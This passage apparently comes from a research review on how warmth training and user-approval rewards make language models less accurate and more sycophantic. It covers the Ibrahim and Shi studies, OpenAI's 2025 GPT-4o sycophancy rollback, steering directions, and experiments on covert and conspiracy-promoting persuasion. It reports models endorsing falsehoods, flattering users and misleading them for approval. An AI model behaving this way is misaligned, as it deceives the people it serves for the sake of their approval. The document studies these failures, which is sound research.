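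This was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. It used no classifier to select tokens or provide a reward. The results are therefore evidence about the effects of aiming for warmth, but only indirect evidence about the classifier-guided methods.

The researchers asked the original and warm models 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medicine), and gave them 125 prompts that invite a model to promote disinformation. The original models had error rates of 4 to 35 percent across tasks. Warm training raised error rates by an average of 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the disinformation prompts and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, which are larger than all four averages and presumably refer to particular models and conditions.

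In an example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, a user asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model answered that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and wrote that declassified American documents supported the claim that he had escaped.

Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks or false beliefs to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

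| What the user adds | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Deference or admiration | 5.2 points |
| An emotion (average of sadness, anger and happiness) | 8.9 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Sycophancy, which means affirming what a user believes whether or not it is true, accounts for only part of the 11 points in the false-belief row. The warm models made about 7 points more errors even when the user expressed no belief, which reflects a general loss of accuracy. The remaining 4 points or so come from giving way to the user.

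### Ruling out other causes

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to style, so the researchers checked for such damage. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A developer who ran only these tests would probably have missed the problem.

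Length explains little of the rise in errors. Warm replies averaged 734 characters and the originals 877, and each additional 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 points lower, so the difference in length accounts for less than half a point. After adjusting for length, the researchers still found a rise of 7.0 points.

The most informative check was cold training, in which the researchers trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. They were consistently lower than the warm models' error rates, significantly so in 79 percent of conditions. This control is weaker for GPT-4o because cold training was unstable and the researchers had to use a lower learning rate, which may have left the cold version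 closer to the original.

Finally, they left the weights alone and put the warmth instructions in a system prompt, the text a developer places ahead of a conversation. Accuracy fell again, though by less on average and less consistently. When the user held a false belief, it fell by up to 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B. Fine-tuning is therefore not the only method that causes the side effect, which makes it more plausible that classifier-guided decoding would cause it too.

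### A second control with a different answer

Training on cold replies shows how another rewritten style affects a model, but not how the conversations affect it without any rewriting. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added that control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on three versions of 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. The first version kept the original replies, and the second made every reply warm. The third, which they call adaptive, matched the tone to the subject: direct for facts, firm for correcting a user, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support.

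The table gives averages over the three models. Honesty is the share of disinformation prompts on which a model did not contradict its own beliefs, and empathy is a language model's rating of replies to counselling questions.

| | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies | Adaptive replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76 percent | 69 percent | 71 percent | 71 percent |
| TriviaQA | 56 percent | 49 percent | 50 percent | 48 percent |
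| MedQA | 64 percent | 59 percent | 59 percent | 60 percent |
| Honesty | 50 percent | 46 percent | 55 percent | 70 percent |
| Empathy (out of 5) | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

Warm training lowered scores on the three knowledge tests no more than training on the unaltered replies did. Shi and colleagues conclude that the drop came mainly from the mismatch between long chat conversations and short test questions.

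Both studies may be right about their own models. Shi and colleagues used ten times as many conversations and a higher learning rate, so their training probably changed the models more, whatever the style. Their models were also small. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control only on models of 32 billion parameters or more, and their one 8-billion-parameter model was the only one to lose general knowledge. Running both controls on the same models would settle much of the dispute, but neither study did this.

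Another experiment by Shi and colleagues gives less support to their paper's title. They collected 4,803 prompts from training sets that resemble the tests, and GPT-4o wrote two replies to each, one always warm and one in a tone suited to the subject. Training on the warm replies left average scores on the three knowledge tests within about a point of where they started. But honesty fell from 50 to 35 percent, with drops in all three models, whereas it was 52 percent after training on the replies with a suitable tone. Both sets used the same prompts, so the difference must come from the replies. Tone may not be the only cause, because a firm reply may also contain more correction than a warm one. Training a model to be warm regardless of subject may therefore make it more likely to endorse something false under pressure, even when its knowledge is intact.

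Only one of these experiments used a reward, and it is the closest to the methods in the earlier sections. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The reward was mainly a judging model's empathy score for each reply, with a smaller term for general quality that included the judging model's rating of accuracy. Empathy on the counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92. TriviaQA accuracy fell from 35 to 29 percent and honesty from 26 to 20 percent, while TruthfulQA and mathematics did not change. Shi and colleagues did only one run and did not train the same model on a reward unrelated to empathy for comparison. The six-point drop in honesty is also a difference of only seven or eight prompts out of 125. The result is therefore only weak additional support for Ibrahim and colleagues' finding.

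Shi and colleagues also checked SocioT's warmth score against people's judgements of which of two replies was more empathetic. The score agreed with them 31 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. In a few handwritten examples, "OK." scored higher than a long, sympathetic reply. Ibrahim and colleagues' conclusion avoids this problem because they had human ratings, but a developer who used the score as a reward for empathy could make a model less empathetic.

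### Why might warmth and error go together?

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn the link between warmth and agreement from people. People soften hard truths and tell white lies to avoid conflict, so kind phrasing often accompanies agreement in human writing. A model trained to use kind phrasing may also learn to agree, even if the training examples contain no falsehoods. The people who rate replies for preference training may strengthen the link by rewarding warmth over correctness.

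The lower accuracy could also come from mistakes GPT-4o introduced when it rewrote the replies. The researchers compared 50 of the 3,667 rewrites with the originals, and a sample of that size has a 36 percent chance of missing a flaw that affects 2 percent of replies. However, cold rewriting carried a similar risk and did not lower accuracy in the same way.

A reply can be both warm and accurate, so the two aims do not always conflict. *FIGS* (2026), a test for sycophancy, includes 50 pairs of replies with the same warm opening and the same reasoning. In each pair, one reply reaches the conclusion the facts support, and the other sides with the user.

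Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for the same separation inside models. They studied agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. For example, if a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, a reply can praise the user and still give the answer 6. They then used activation steering, adding a separate direction to the hidden states for each behaviour.

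In Qwen3 30B, steering toward agreement with false claims changed the rate of such agreement by 16.6 points, averaged over layers, and changed the rates of praise and of agreement with true claims by about 1 point at most. Steering praise changed praise by 9.3 points and the other two behaviours by 0.4. Steering was less selective in Llama 8B, where praise changed by 38.8 points and one of the other behaviours by 7.9. The directions representing agreement with true and false claims were almost the same in the early layers (a cosine similarity of 0.99), but their similarity fell to 0.07 by layer 25. This means that even when a model echoes a false claim, it represents doing so differently from agreeing with a true one.

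These experiments used arithmetic and simple factual questions that the models had been shown to answer correctly. On harder questions, the effects were weaker but still selective. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not test warmth or emotional validation, which may be more closely tied to agreement than praise is. Their results show only that a carefully chosen direction can separate the behaviours. Fine-tuning on warm replies, or rewarding a warmth score, does nothing to keep them separate.

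This evidence suggests that the link between warmth and inaccuracy is learned rather than unavoidable. If so, the remedy would be a better training target. Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy jointly, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement. Adaptive tone is a version of the second idea, but it reduced empathy to 3.3, below the untrained models' 3.7. It also left most sycophancy in place. In the experiment with 4,803 prompts, it raised the share of questions on which Llama 8B resisted the user's view only from 3.7 to 9.6 percent.

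Other researchers have tried to reduce sycophancy directly. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports training a small model to give the correct answer both with and without added context that could sway it. The model's sycophancy rate fell from 24 to 1 percent with no loss of accuracy, though the test used only 100 questions of the kind it had trained on. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports lower sycophancy in two Gemma models after retraining only the neurons most associated with it.

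A developer also needs a score that distinguishes kindness from deference, and existing scores are unreliable. *FIGS* found that the scorer in ELEPHANT, an established sycophancy test, flagged warm replies whose conclusions were justified. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) found that after human-written replies were rewritten to show that the writer had listened, almost all of them counted as validating the user. A reward that penalised such scores would discourage a model from showing that it had listened. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this problem by counting wrong answers rather than sympathetic phrases.

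### User approval as a reward

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days after its release. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

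OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the base model is equally likely to write a frank reply and a flattering one. The frank reply scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while the flattering reply scores 0.4 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of v and the main reward a weight of 1 − v, the frank reply's total reward minus the flattering reply's is 0.6 − v. With β = 0.1, the odds of a frank reply over a flattering one after training are exp((0.6 − v)/0.1).

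| Weight on approval | Frank reply's lead | Share of flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 percent |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.7 percent |
| 0.6 | 0 | 50 percent |
| 0.7 | −0.1 | 73 percent |

At a weight of 0.3, the combined reward is still higher for frank replies than for flattering ones, yet flattery is about nineteen times as common as before. Users' approval is informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but optimising it causes trouble, as with any other proxy reward.

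OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. But that trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up data used as a reward in training, so it was unlikely to reveal the flaw, just as Perspective scores cannot reveal the mistakes of a model trained on them. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since promised to add such a test and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release.

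The case shows that a model trained with a reward based on approval can pass ordinary tests and still fail in use. It is weaker evidence that the reward caused the failure, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, changed several things at once, and has not published a comparison in which only the thumbs-up reward differs.

### Reversed and hidden steering

Changing a sign is usually enough to make a method steer a model away from a quality instead of toward it. A negative α makes DExperts produce toxic text instead of reducing it, and a negative w does the same in reward-guided decoding. Vennemeyer and colleagues warn that their steering directions could be used to make a model more flattering or more deferential.

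Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, used plain instructions to make models argue for or against conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a theory they were unsure about with one of these models. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Participants rated the models that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more afterwards. A developer who used such ratings as a reward would train the model to mislead.

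Later corrections reversed the harm, and instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

Steering can also be hidden. A provider could add a classifier for a political stance to the logits, and a user who sees only the finished reply could not directly detect it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether this general kind of covert influence works in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and the third group then had one openly persuasive conversation.

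| | Change in attitude | Equivalent on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

Some of the gap may reflect timing, since the effect of a conversation fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained after a month. If the same share remained here, the open conversation would still have shifted attitudes by about 0.14 standard deviations, four times as much as the covert chatbot. The amount of exposure is probably more important, because the covert chatbot could argue only when a user raised the policy, and most people do not often ask a chatbot about economic policy.

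Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an argument. The effects measured in surveys are strong. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, mainly because it could supply more information faster. But Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that there is no evidence of comparable effects outside such studies.

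Hiding the intent to persuade doesn't seem to make an AI more persuasive either. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling participants that an AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory did not detectably weaken its effect. Even a model instructed only to supply relevant facts and counterarguments, not to persuade, lowered belief by 11.6 points. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that telling a model to argue for a side made it much more persuasive, while its own unprompted slant had no detectable effect.

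Using a classifier to secretly steer a model's stance would therefore probably change few minds. The methods in the earlier sections mostly alter wording, whereas these studies attribute persuasion to evidence and argument. This is an inference, because none of the studies steered a stance with a classifier. Even a small average effect could involve many people, since a shift of one percentage point among 500 million users would be 5 million people.

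The covert chatbot also argued against what its users believed, whereas a sycophantic model agrees with its users, who then have no reason to resist. The warmth experiments measured what such a model writes, and the persuasion experiments measured the effects of a chatbot arguing a case. Neither followed people who spent weeks with a warm model that confirmed their mistakes.
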